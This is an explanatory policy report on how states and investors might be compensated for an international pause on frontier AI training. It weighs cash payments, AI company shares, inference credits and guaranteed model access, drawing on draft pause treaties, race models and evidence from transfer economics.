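# Cash payments versus in-kind benefits as compensation for pausing frontier AI

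## What a pause would stop, who would lose, and what they could be offered

A pause on frontier AI would be an international agreement to stop training AI models above a set scale while people keep using existing models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who want a pause mainly fear that humans could lose control of much stronger systems. But some countries and companies would lose income, or progress they were counting on, and might refuse to take part unless someone compensated them.

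Compensation could be money or an in-kind benefit, meaning a specific good or service such as access to a model or a shipment of chips. No government has offered either in exchange for a pause, so the evidence comes from published pause proposals, research on sharing AI's benefits, the economics of transfers, and older bargains over dangerous technology.

### What would stop and what would carry on

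Developers create a model by training it. Specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust, step by step, the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity that AI chips supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP.

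The fullest draft of a pause treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold development back for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be capped separately at 10²³ FLOP, so owners could adjust an old model but not make it much stronger.

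Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Any larger group of chips would have to sit in a declared facility under inspection. The training limit is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Those models would stay in use, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute without a special exemption.

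Chip owners would keep their property and could go on selling inference. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would continue, but research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips would stop. The permission to run old models has conditions, which would also apply to anyone compensated with access to them. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. Scher and colleagues place few restrictions on inference because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If a pause came only after somebody had trained a model that could, they would want controls on running models as well. So the later a pause begins, the more conditions a promise of access to existing models would probably carry.

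### Who would lose

A pause would delay some of AI's benefits to developing countries. The length of the delay depends on how fast those benefits would have arrived without a pause, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that software spreads more easily than machinery and that the leading chatbots are already available in most countries. But using AI requires hardware and a reliable internet connection, and the report cites analyses in which rich countries gain more or gain sooner.

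A pause might also delay a period in which poor countries fall further behind rich ones. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes that AI will speed up growth in rich countries, and expects poor countries to get a relatively small boost from the first wave of AI that does mental work, while exporting gets harder for them. But nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to the GovAI report, and a delay in new medicines or higher wages could be a serious loss for them. It is uncertain how large a claim to compensation poor countries would have, and some might even gain from a pause.

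Chip exporters would lose sales. A few firms dominate the trade. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine that advanced chips require. Under MIRI's draft, these firms could still sell to member states, with a presumption that the treaty body would approve each chip sale, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of refusal. The two leading powers could also cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion". The ban on designing faster or more efficient AI chips would also reduce sales, since a better chip is the main reason to replace one that still works.

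Compute investors are the companies, lenders and state funds that have paid for AI data centres and the chips inside them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment estimate this year's spending at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies, roughly 2% of US GDP, and almost $1 trillion worldwide. Inference would still earn money during a pause, so investors would lose only the difference between what today's models can earn and what they hoped to earn from models not yet trained. AI chips last only a few years, so much of the loss on hardware already bought would fall early in a long pause. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, so many of the largest claims would fall on the US government, which would itself be leading the pause.

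Companies do not sign treaties. Their losses count here because governments weigh them when deciding whether to join.

### When a state would join without being paid

A state gains from joining a pause when

R + T ≥ L

where R is the value to that state of the risk its joining would avoid, T is the value to it of the compensation, and L is what it gives up. This is the participation condition. The smallest compensation that works is L − R, and where R is already at least as large as L the state needs nothing. All three terms are the recipient's own valuations, so T can differ from what the donor spent (a data centre that costs a billion dollars counts for whatever the recipient thinks it is worth).

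R is easy to overstate because it should include only the extra safety that comes from a country's own signature. A small country without a frontier AI industry would get most of the added safety whether it signed or not. L depends on how unpleasant it is to stay outside the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, non-members could not freely buy AI chips and might face sanctions and visa bans. Compensation is only one way to satisfy the inequality, since persuasion raises R and this kind of pressure lowers L.

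For the great powers there is a formal answer to when self-interest is enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. The pause is temporary, so somebody still gets there in the end. A winner that paused wins safely, while a winner that raced runs a 15% risk of catastrophe for both sides, a figure the modellers base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure everything else against it. C is the cost of the catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

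C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both paused. B, the head start that racing gives, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

If two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each will stay in a mutual pause if it thinks the catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good (a C of at least about 1.6). A state would pause while the other raced only if it put C at nearly 9 or higher. Between those values, pausing together and racing together are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. If losing matters less, with W at 0.7, a mutual pause holds when C is at least about 0.8.

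A pause is harder to secure when one state is behind. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both paused, and both states put C at 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard would rather race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% and its expected payoff from 0.10 to about 0.18. Roussel and colleagues include no payments, but if one is added, the laggard would pause in return for anything it values at more than about 0.08, or 8% of a safe win. A safe win here means geopolitical supremacy, so even 8% of it is worth a lot. If the laggard put C above about 3.7, it would pause without payment.

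The model has two players, one round and a cost of catastrophe on which both sides agree. The paper predicts that more players would leave less room for a pause. The model does not cover countries outside the race, but its arithmetic suggests that as a state's chance of winning falls towards zero, so does the payment needed to stop it from racing. For such a country, L includes only the more ordinary losses of delayed benefits, lost sales and disappointing investments. Compensation matters for the states where those losses still outweigh the risk avoided.

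### The forms compensation could take

Dennis and colleagues identify three approaches to sharing AI's benefits. Donors can share the financial proceeds, access to finished AI systems, or the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data and skilled people. Most of the reasons their GovAI report gives for sharing have nothing to do with a pause, but one fits closely: leading states could tie benefits to compliance with international safety rules.

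The table applies the three approaches to compensation for a pause. Something is fungible if the recipient can spend it on, or exchange it for, anything else.

| Form | What the recipient gets | Fungible? | GovAI approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money now | A payment or a series of payments | Yes | Proceeds |
| Share of future AI income | Equity in AI companies, or a cut of their profits or of the tax on them | Yes, once income arrives; equity if the holder may sell it | Proceeds |
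| Model access | A guaranteed right to use existing models | No | Access |
| Inference credits | An allowance for running AI models | Only across models and uses | Access |
| Chips and data centres | Hardware on the recipient's own territory | Partly, if the rules allow resale or rental | Resources |
| Know-how | Designs, methods and training for engineers | No | Resources |
| Research funding | Grants for laboratories and scientists | Only within research | Resources, as the nearest fit |

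These categories sometimes overlap. The GovAI report counts compute as either a resource or a form of access, depending on who controls it. A country with inference credits uses chips that somebody else runs and can switch off, while a country with its own data centre decides what to run, within whatever limits inspectors enforce. Openly released models count as access, even though the recipient holds the weights and can alter them. Each form of benefit carries its own risk of spreading dangerous capabilities, and the risk is most obvious for model weights, chips and know-how.

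### What pause proposals offer

MIRI's draft offers other countries very little. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger, and add in one sentence that benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage them, but none of the fifteen articles requires anyone to provide those benefits. The preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, in imitation of the 1970 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under the article on testing new models, members can access a model they did not train only if its owner agrees. Members would gain permission to make, own and use AI chips under supervision. The drafters call this a positive incentive, which it is for a country with a chip industry, but a country that cannot afford the chips would gain little from it.

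In an appendix sketching how the world might reach such a treaty in stages, the drafters mention pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. They do not say who would contribute to the pool or what anyone could take from it.

Their offer to chip owners is more concrete. Governments could buy the chips, or leave them with their owners and subsidise the electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price to make sure they are destroyed. The drafters also point out that if the United States used its constitutional power to take private property for public use, it would have to pay the owners. These measures are meant to bring chips under inspection. They would not cover the profit an investor had expected from a bigger model, and the owner of a data centre that stays in private hands and keeps running old models might receive nothing.

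*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, combines a milder restriction with a more generous package. In its "Plan A", the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Plan A is not strictly a pause, because companies keep training stronger models under a shared, rising ceiling until they stop for some years at about the level of the best human experts. Chip exporters would have little reason to object, because the scenario's limit on compute production, as quoted in a LessWrong commentary on Plan A, still allows fourfold growth every year. The plan also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so know-how reaches everyone without a separate promise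 of technology transfer.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post summarising the scenario, gives the specific terms for other countries. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself in the post. Other states follow the rules as observers with hardly any vote. In return they can host data centres, use the AIs and receive part of the wealth that AI later produces. This package covers all three of GovAI's approaches. Alexander calls the offer a nice gesture but does not think it "strictly necessary", since no other country can do much with AI by itself. On that view, T would be a gift, because the two superpowers could manage without anyone else's consent.

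## The case for paying in money

Compensation matters only as much as the state receiving it values it, and economists have a short argument that money does best by that measure. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008), a survey of why governments so often help households with goods instead of cash, presents this argument as the traditional view. The argument and nearly all the evidence on it come from households, so applying them to states considering a treaty is an extrapolation.

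### Why money is worth at least as much as goods

Suppose a donor can give a country either $100 million or goods with a market price of $100 million. The country could use the money to buy those same goods, and it would buy something else only if it preferred that. So the money is worth at least as much to the country as the goods, and more if it would rather buy something else.

Money's advantage over goods depends on two conditions. The goods must be on sale, because money can't buy something nobody will sell, such as a model that its owner keeps private. The recipient must also be unable to resell the goods at full price, because otherwise it could turn them into cash and the two forms of compensation would be worth the same.

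The loss from giving goods instead of money depends on how much of the good the recipient would have bought with an equal gift of cash. In *Testing Paternalism*, Cunha (2011) calls a gift infra-marginal if it is no bigger than that amount, and calls any excess extra-marginal. The infra-marginal part is as good as money, since it frees the same sum from the recipient's own budget. The extra-marginal part is worth only what the recipient gains from having more of the good than it would have chosen.

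Here is an invented example. A country receives $100 million of inference credits, which it cannot resell. It would have bought $30 million of inference itself, with or without a gift of cash. It has some use for the other $70 million of credits, but values them at only 40 cents per dollar. The gift is then worth

$30 million + 0.4 × $70 million = $58 million

to the country, and the remaining $42 million of the market price does nothing to persuade it. If the country could resell its spare credits at 60 cents per dollar, it would sell all of them and the gift would be worth $72 million.

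Now suppose this country needs compensation worth $80 million to join. The donor could offer $80 million in cash, but would need to offer $155 million in credits, because each dollar of credits beyond the first $30 million is worth only 40 cents to the country. The comparison would change if the donor could supply credits for much less than their market price, which may be possible for models that already exist. In the original example, credits are cheaper than cash if $100 million of them costs the donor less than $58 million.

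The donor also has to guess that the country values spare credits at 40 cents. If it guessed 80 cents, it would believe its offer was worth $86 million and might not understand why the country refused to sign. A donor paying in money doesn't have to guess the recipient's tastes, though it must still work out how large a payment the country needs. Money also suits very different claimants. A country that loses chip exports could spend its payment on retraining engineers, and a country that expected cheaper medical care from AI could hire nurses.

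### When goods can do better

Governments still mostly give goods rather than cash. According to Currie and Gahvari, about 93% of US public spending on transfers to children was in kind in 2002, counting public schools, up from about 87% in 1980. Their survey reviews economists' explanations for this, some of which apply to states better than others do.

The leading explanation is paternalism, together with the closely related idea that donors care what recipients consume. In one of the survey's examples, rich people have an income of 525, poor people have 100, and the rich get some satisfaction from seeing the poor consume a particular good, such as housing. The best policy is then to tax each rich person 125 to provide a poor person with 125 of housing, and the poor spend their own 100 on everything else. If the poor received the 125 in cash, they would spend 112.5 on housing and 112.5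 on other things, which would make them slightly happier but the rich less happy.

A donor that is paying for a signature has little reason to accept this trade. If it pays in school credits because it thinks schools are good for the country, the offer is worth less to the government that has to sign, and the donor must offer more. But donors would care if a recipient bought chips to train a forbidden model, and this version of the argument applies best here. It justifies preventing a few dangerous purchases, which restricts recipients much less than choosing all their purchases would.

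Currie and Gahvari also note that the argument for paternalism is particularly strong when aid for children goes to their parents, who may not fully take the children's interests into account. The relation between a government and its citizens is similar. The government signs the treaty and receives the money, while the citizens wait longer for new medicines and higher wages. If a corrupt government kept the payment, the donor would have paid for a signature, but the people who lost by the pause would get nothing. If compensation is meant to be fair to those people, there is some reason to provide vaccines or clinics, or to send money directly to households, which bypasses the government and still lets people choose what to buy.

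Another explanation is self-targeting. If a government offers cash to the poor, everyone has a reason to claim to be poor, but others stay away if it offers something only poor people want, such as very small flats. States' incomes are public, so donors would not need self-targeting to find the poor ones. But donors cannot easily observe how much a state expects to lose from a pause, and every state has a reason to exaggerate. Credits might help a little, because they are worth most to countries that really intended to use AI. However, self-targeting works only if claiming imposes a burden that deters the wrong claimants more than the right ones, and a country with no use for AI would still accept free credits if it could get anything at all out of them.

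The difficulty of applying for in-kind benefits can also deter the people who need them most. Currie and Gahvari cite research by William Reeder, who found that the poorest American households were less likely to live in public housing than slightly better-off ones, perhaps because the poorest had trouble applying. A poor country with few officials who understand AI contracts might have similar trouble with a complicated offer of model access.

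Price effects are a further reason to give goods, because a large gift of goods adds to supply and can lower prices, while a large gift of money adds to demand and can raise them. For most things a country might buy, a compensation payment would be too small to change the world price. Even $10 billion spent entirely on AI compute would be only about 1% of what companies worldwide are spending on AI this year, by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate. Price effects could matter more if a pause capped chip production, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. If many recipients then tried to spend their payments on compute, some of the money would go toward bidding up the price of a fixed supply, and a donor would help them more by releasing some of its own computing capacity.

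The Samaritan's dilemma arises when a donor cannot bear to see the recipient in trouble. The recipient knows that more help will come, so it spends the first gift too quickly. Gifts that it cannot use up early, such as schooling, reduce the temptation. A government in a pause might likewise spend its payment in the first year, then threaten to leave unless it gets another. But a donor can deal with this by paying in yearly instalments, without switching to goods.

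Politics may be the most important exception in practice. Currie and Gahvari conclude that politics "must also be part of the story" of in-kind benefits for households, and it could matter for a pause too. A legislature might vote more readily for credits bought from its own AI companies than for payments to foreign governments, and those companies would lobby for the credits. If the legislature would approve $100 million of credits but not $58 million of cash, the credits are the better offer, even though the recipient in the example would value the two equally.

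Much of the remaining theory does not apply to states. A large part of it concerns goods such as childcare that encourage people to work and so raise income tax revenue, but states do not pay income tax.

### Food or cash in Mexico

A randomised trial in Mexico directly tested how much the form of a gift matters. The government's food programme, the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario (PAL), delivers a monthly basket of ten foods to poor rural households. When it began in late 2003, the government also ran an experiment in 208 villages. It randomly chose whether the eligible households in each village would receive the food, an unrestricted cash payment of equal value, or nothing.

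These very poor households consumed less than two dollars per person per day, and 18% of the children had anaemia. The gifts were worth about 12% of a household's previous consumption, which was enough to change behaviour. Researchers from Mexico's public health institute recorded what people ate before the programme and again about two years later, and measured the children's health.

Cunha found that both gifts raised total consumption, with no detectable difference between them in how much food people consumed. The standard argument implies this result, because every household would have bought at least as much food as the basket contained if given cash. Households given cash spent very little of it on alcohol or tobacco and most of it on nutritious food such as fruit and vegetables.

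Cunha did find some distortion when looking at the ten foods separately. The dried beans were a small part of what families ate anyway, so they worked much like cash. Many families received more powdered milk than they would have bought, and they consumed more of it than families who received cash. Even so, many households reported drinking less milk than the programme had given them, which suggests that they stored, sold or gave away the rest. The milk probably explains why children in the food villages took in somewhat more iron. But after two years the children's height, weight, sickness and anaemia did not differ between the food and cash villages, and the food cost at least 20% more to administer than the cash.

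The trial is good evidence that a gift of goods works like cash when it is small compared with what the recipient would have bought. That supports the logic of the standard argument, but it doesn't show that inference credits would work like cash. Food takes up a large part of a poor family's budget, while many of the countries that might receive credits spend little on AI. For them the credits would be more like the milk than the beans, and much of the gift might go unused. Paying states in kind would therefore probably waste more value than the trial suggests.

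It also provides little evidence about misuse. The finding on alcohol and tobacco is reassuring about poor families, but a government could use the cash to endanger the people who paid it, which a village household could not. Nobody in the trial had to agree to anything in return, so it could not measure which gift would be better at winning consent.

### Shares of future AI income

A donor that is unwilling or unable to pay the full amount now could instead promise a share of future AI earnings. This would appeal to countries whose main fear is that others will grow rich from AI without them.

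The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. The proposal defines such profits relative to the size of the world economy, and one suggested threshold is 1% of the world's annual output. That is now more than $1 trillion, which no company yet earns. Companies might sign early because they would probably never have to pay, and if they did, they would be rich enough to do so.

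O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to spread the benefits of AI, and it fits badly with a pause. Profits on that scale would probably require much better models than today's, which a pause would delay, so recipients might get nothing during a 20-year pause. A government that discounts the future at 10% a year would value a dollar due in 20 years at about 15 cents, before allowing for the chance that the profits never come or that the company does not pay.

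Governments could instead hold shares in AI companies and pay part of the return to other countries. US proposals of this kind have so far been about sharing AI wealth with the American public. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The American broadcaster WBOC reported in *Anthropic AI Disruptions* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would own stock in AI companies. For such a fund to compensate other countries for a pause, Congress would have to add foreign governments or their citizens as beneficiaries.

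In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and might address problems such as AI's disruption of workers' jobs. The fund is a practical example of a claim on future AI income, although Anthropic did not set it up to compensate anyone for a pause.

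The claim is large but uncertain. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported in June that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round. At that valuation, 5% would be worth about $48 billion, enough for a single payment of about $70 to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. If the fund instead kept its capital and paid out 4% a year, each person would get less than $3 annually.

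Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to any of the shares yet. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later for its stock market listing. It quotes the filing as saying that the company has already contributed the shares. They belong to a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board decides who gets them until it approves rules for governing the fund. The fund may also sell or transfer the shares, so it could give some to a foreign government or a development fund if the board wished. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) tells readers to expect no dividends, so any recipient that needed a regular income would have to sell shares.

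### What a pause would do to the shares

The main objection to paying in AI shares is that they may lose value when a pause takes effect, just when the recipient needs the compensation. If they did, the holder would gain from ending the pause. These two problems need different answers.

Share prices have given some hints about the first half. On Saturday 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in developing new models, and other AI leaders quickly agreed. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday morning the chip designer Nvidia fell by more than 3% and a broad index of chip companies by almost 6%. But Alphabet, which owns Google, rose by almost 2%, and Microsoft and Meta also gained. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slows, the big technology companies can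 stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have.

This is only one morning of trading, at a time when oil had risen above $108 a barrel and investors expected higher interest rates. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced it would stop training. Still, high oil prices and interest rates do not easily explain why chip companies fell while some of their largest customers rose.

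Share prices fell more on 5 November, after the US midterm elections. Technology companies lost about $2 trillion in value and the Nasdaq fell by more than 5% (Nam, 2026, *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*). The S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Investors feared that a Democratic Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres. Limits on data centres would make it harder to sell inference as well as to train models, whereas the pause in MIRI's draft would leave existing data centres running. The November fall is therefore a poor estimate of a pause's effect, although it shows how sensitive these shares are to politics.

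Anthropic was not yet on the stock market on either date, but its accounts suggest that a pause would hurt it more than Alphabet or Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The June valuation was about 14 times that annual figure, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow much larger. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the core of the business plan is using AI to improve AI, which a pause would forbid. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it could not simply stop spending and live off what it has. However, a pause would also bind its competitors, so none of them could overtake it with a better model.

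A fall in share price mainly hurts a recipient that accepted shares at the old price. If the two sides value the shares after the pause begins, the price already reflects the pause, and the donor can hand over more shares to reach the agreed sum. A mixed portfolio would also fall less than a stake in one AI laboratory. The terms of the agreement can therefore mostly address the first half of the objection.

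Compensation in AI shares can give a state a reason to want the pause to end, while annual payments that stop with the pause give it a reason to want the pause to continue. A state whose shares are worth $3 billion during the pause and $5 billion if it ends would gain $2 billion from ending it. A state receiving $200 million a year would lose $2 billion (somewhat less after discounting) by ending a pause that had ten years left to run.

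Anthropic's fund would add to this effect if recipients had a right to its income, because the fund's stake grows with the share price. By Token Runner's arithmetic, the stake could reach about 11% once the share price reaches 3.375 times its starting level. If the starting level matched the June valuation, the fund would grow more than sevenfold, from about $48 billion to about $360 billion, while an ordinary shareholder's investment would slightly more than triple. If a pause kept the share price flat, the stake would stay at 5%.

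It then matters whether the holder could do anything to end the pause. It would have little power as a shareholder. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the class of shares that the fund holds has no vote. Those shares would generally become voting shares if the fund passed them to an outsider, but the company's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, and an independent trust generally appoints the majority of the board. The holder's influence would come from being a government. A small state with hardly any say in the treaty could do little harm. But the United States would be leading the pause and could end it if it chose. A large American public fund is therefore a bigger danger than a gift of shares abroad, because every rise in AI share prices would be income for American voters.

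Donors could take back the shares of any country that left the pause. This would discourage a country from leaving on its own, but not from arguing that the pause should end for everyone. Donors could also fix the payment in dollars and use AI profits to fund it, so that the recipient would not gain if the share price rose.

A rival power may race because it fears that the winner will take everything. A share of the winner's gains makes losing less terrible, which yearly payments cannot do. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this corresponds to a smaller winner's advantage, W. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 halved the level of harm from a catastrophe at which two evenly matched states would keep to a mutual pause, but a cut of that size would mean promising the loser roughly 30% of the prize. If a 5% share cut W only to 0.95, the threshold would fall only from about 1.6 to about 1.5. Shares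 might therefore be worth their risks between great powers, if they were large and the promise was believable. For a country not in the race, payments that last as long as the pause look better.

### Whether the money would buy chips

If chips are freely traded, a recipient could spend the money on hardware to train a forbidden model, and the donor would be funding what it wanted to prevent. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, $100 million would buy 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips, excluding the cost of the building and electricity. Running at full efficiency, those chips would reach the draft's training limit in about half a week.

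But a pause could hardly work in such a world, since any state or company with its own money could do the same. A serious pause agreement has to control who buys chips and how they use them. Under MIRI's draft, a member that spent its compensation on 3,200 chips would have to keep them under inspection and could use them only for permitted work, such as running old models. The controls would also have to cover rented compute, because a government that cannot import chips can still pay to use someone else's.

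The objection is strong where chip controls are poor and much weaker where they are good. In between, controls stop most buyers, but a determined one can get around them through smugglers or front companies. Extra money makes a difference in these cases, mainly for a state that wants to cheat and could not otherwise afford to. Donors could pay such a state in small instalments and stop at the first sign of an undeclared purchase, although they could not undo the purchases it had already made.

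Paying in kind reduces this risk but does not remove it. The country in the invented example had planned to spend $30 million of its own money on inference. Once it has the credits, it can spend that $30 million on chips instead.

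## The case for guaranteed access to existing models and cheap computing to run them

In-kind benefits rarely work better than cash when the donor has to buy them. Access to existing AI models may be different, because their owners have already paid for the training, and serving one more user takes only some chip time and electricity. If that costs the donor much less than the access is worth to the recipient state, offering access could win the state's consent at a lower cost than cash.

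Neither MIRI's draft treaty nor Plan A spells out an offer of guaranteed access to existing models and cheap computing to run them, so its terms have to be worked out from how companies sell AI now.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

A promise of access is worth little unless it names the models, because a donor that could choose the model after signing could keep its promise with a weaker one. Companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. According to the LessWrong essay *commodifying thinking*, output from Claude Fable costs $50 per million tokens, ten times as much as output from the weaker Haiku 4.5. At those prices, $100 million would buy 2 trillion tokens from Fable or 20 trillion from Haiku.

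The guarantee must also specify how people will reach the model. An application such as ChatGPT is enough for a student or a nurse. A health ministry that wants to build a model into its own software needs either a programming interface (API), through which its software sends requests to the model, or the model's weights, which it could download and run itself if the owner released them. Dennis and colleagues point out that an API lets the owner enforce rules on the model's use and limit how far outsiders alter it. A donor worried about misuse would therefore probably offer an API rather than the weights.

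A guarantee of access needs to specify both how much a recipient can use in total and how fast. In January 2025, Google offered one of its models free through an API, but limited use to 50 requests a day and 32,000 tokens a minute. That is enough to test an idea but far too little to run a national tax helpline. A recipient would also want the same priority as paying customers when chips are short, since a large allowance is no use if requests sit in a queue.

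Hosting the model in the donor's existing data centres is cheapest and keeps the weights under the owner's control. But some countries' laws may forbid hospitals from sending patients' records abroad. Local hosting would solve that problem, though somebody would have to pay for the data centre and protect the weights from theft.

The guarantee should last as long as the pause, because the recipient's losses continue throughout it. Companies usually retire old models once they have better ones. They would have less reason to do so during a pause, but the contract should still specify whether the owner may substitute another model and who decides whether the substitute is good enough.

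Auditors could use the same records to verify a slowdown and to check what each recipient country received. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, including the user and the model. The companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

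### When credits beat cash

Let V be the value of the credits to the recipient and C their true cost to the donor. Credits beat cash when

V / C > 1

because a dollar of cash costs the donor a dollar and is worth a dollar to the recipient. C includes everything the donor gives up by supplying the credits, including any sales it could have made with the same chips, so it can be far below the list price or equal to it.

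In the earlier invented example, $100 million of inference credits were worth $58 million to the country. Suppose they cost the donor $25 million to supply. V/C is then about 2.3, so each dollar the donor spends on credits does more than twice as much to persuade the country as a dollar of cash. The country needed compensation worth $80 million, which took $155 million of credits. Supplying those credits would cost the donor about $39 million, less than half the $80 million it would pay in cash.

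The $25 million figure is invented, but data centre costs make something like it possible. According to *The finances of AI*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the $38 billion over five to ten years, operating costs are only about 11% to 19% of the yearly total, and the owner has already spent the rest whether or not the chips are in use.

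Few chips are idle now, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If the donor could have sold the same capacity to someone else at full price, the credits cost it $100 million in lost sales and V/C falls to 0.58. The donor would do better to sell the capacity, give the country $58 million in cash, which the country would value as much as the credits, and keep the other $42 million. Credits beat cash only if other customers would have bought less than 44% of the capacity.

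Credits can also replace sales to the recipient. The country in the example was already going to buy $30 million of inference. If it would have bought from the donor's companies, those companies lose $30 million in sales, and running the other $70 million of credits costs $17.5 million. The total cost is then $47.5 million even if the chips would otherwise sit idle, and V/C is only about 1.2. Credits therefore cost the donor least in countries that are not yet customers, but those countries may also have the least use for them.

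The cost of the credits also differs between the government and the country as a whole. A government doesn't usually own frontier models, so it would have to buy the credits from companies. At list price, taxpayers would pay $100 million and the companies would gain up to $75 million. The credits would be cheap for the donor country as a whole, but its finance ministry would count only the $100 million cost. To keep the saving for itself, the government would have to negotiate a price near cost, perhaps while settling the rules under which the companies could keep running their models.

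### Quotas, credits, subsidies and lower prices

A free quota gives each person or organisation a small allowance. It reaches citizens without passing through their government, and the donor pays almost nothing for unused allowances. But people can't pool their quotas, so even a million of them couldn't be used to run a system for a national health service. A government with inference credits could instead give them all to its health service, or divide them among local firms and universities.

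Both quotas and credits make AI free to the user, which encourages waste. If a request costs the donor 25 cents to serve, a user with free access will make it even if the answer is worth 5 cents to them. A partial subsidy discourages the least valuable requests because the user pays part of the price.

If the donor let the country buy services at 25 cents per dollar of list price, which just covers running costs, the country would still want the full $100 million worth, since it values even the spare capacity at 40 cents per dollar. It would pay $25 million for services worth $58 million to it, a gain of $33 million. The discount would cost the donor nothing if the chips would otherwise have been idle and the country was not already a customer.

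The donor could then add $25 million in cash. The country would gain $58 million in total, the same as from free credits, at the same cost to the donor. But the country could keep the cash if it turned out to need less AI than expected. If it valued the spare capacity at only 10 cents, free credits would be worth $37 million to it, while cash plus the right to buy at cost would be worth $47.5 million. This combination is at least as good as free credits for the recipient, and the donor doesn't have to guess how much AI the country will use. However, as with any cash payment, the country might spend the money on chips, and a legislature might not approve the payment.

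Governments already subsidise other goods for poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues cite Gavi, an alliance through which donors help pay for vaccines, and also mention loans and other export finance. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of financing for other countries to buy American AI technology. That is very little for a programme of this kind, and because countries have to repay loans, only the favourable terms would count as compensation.

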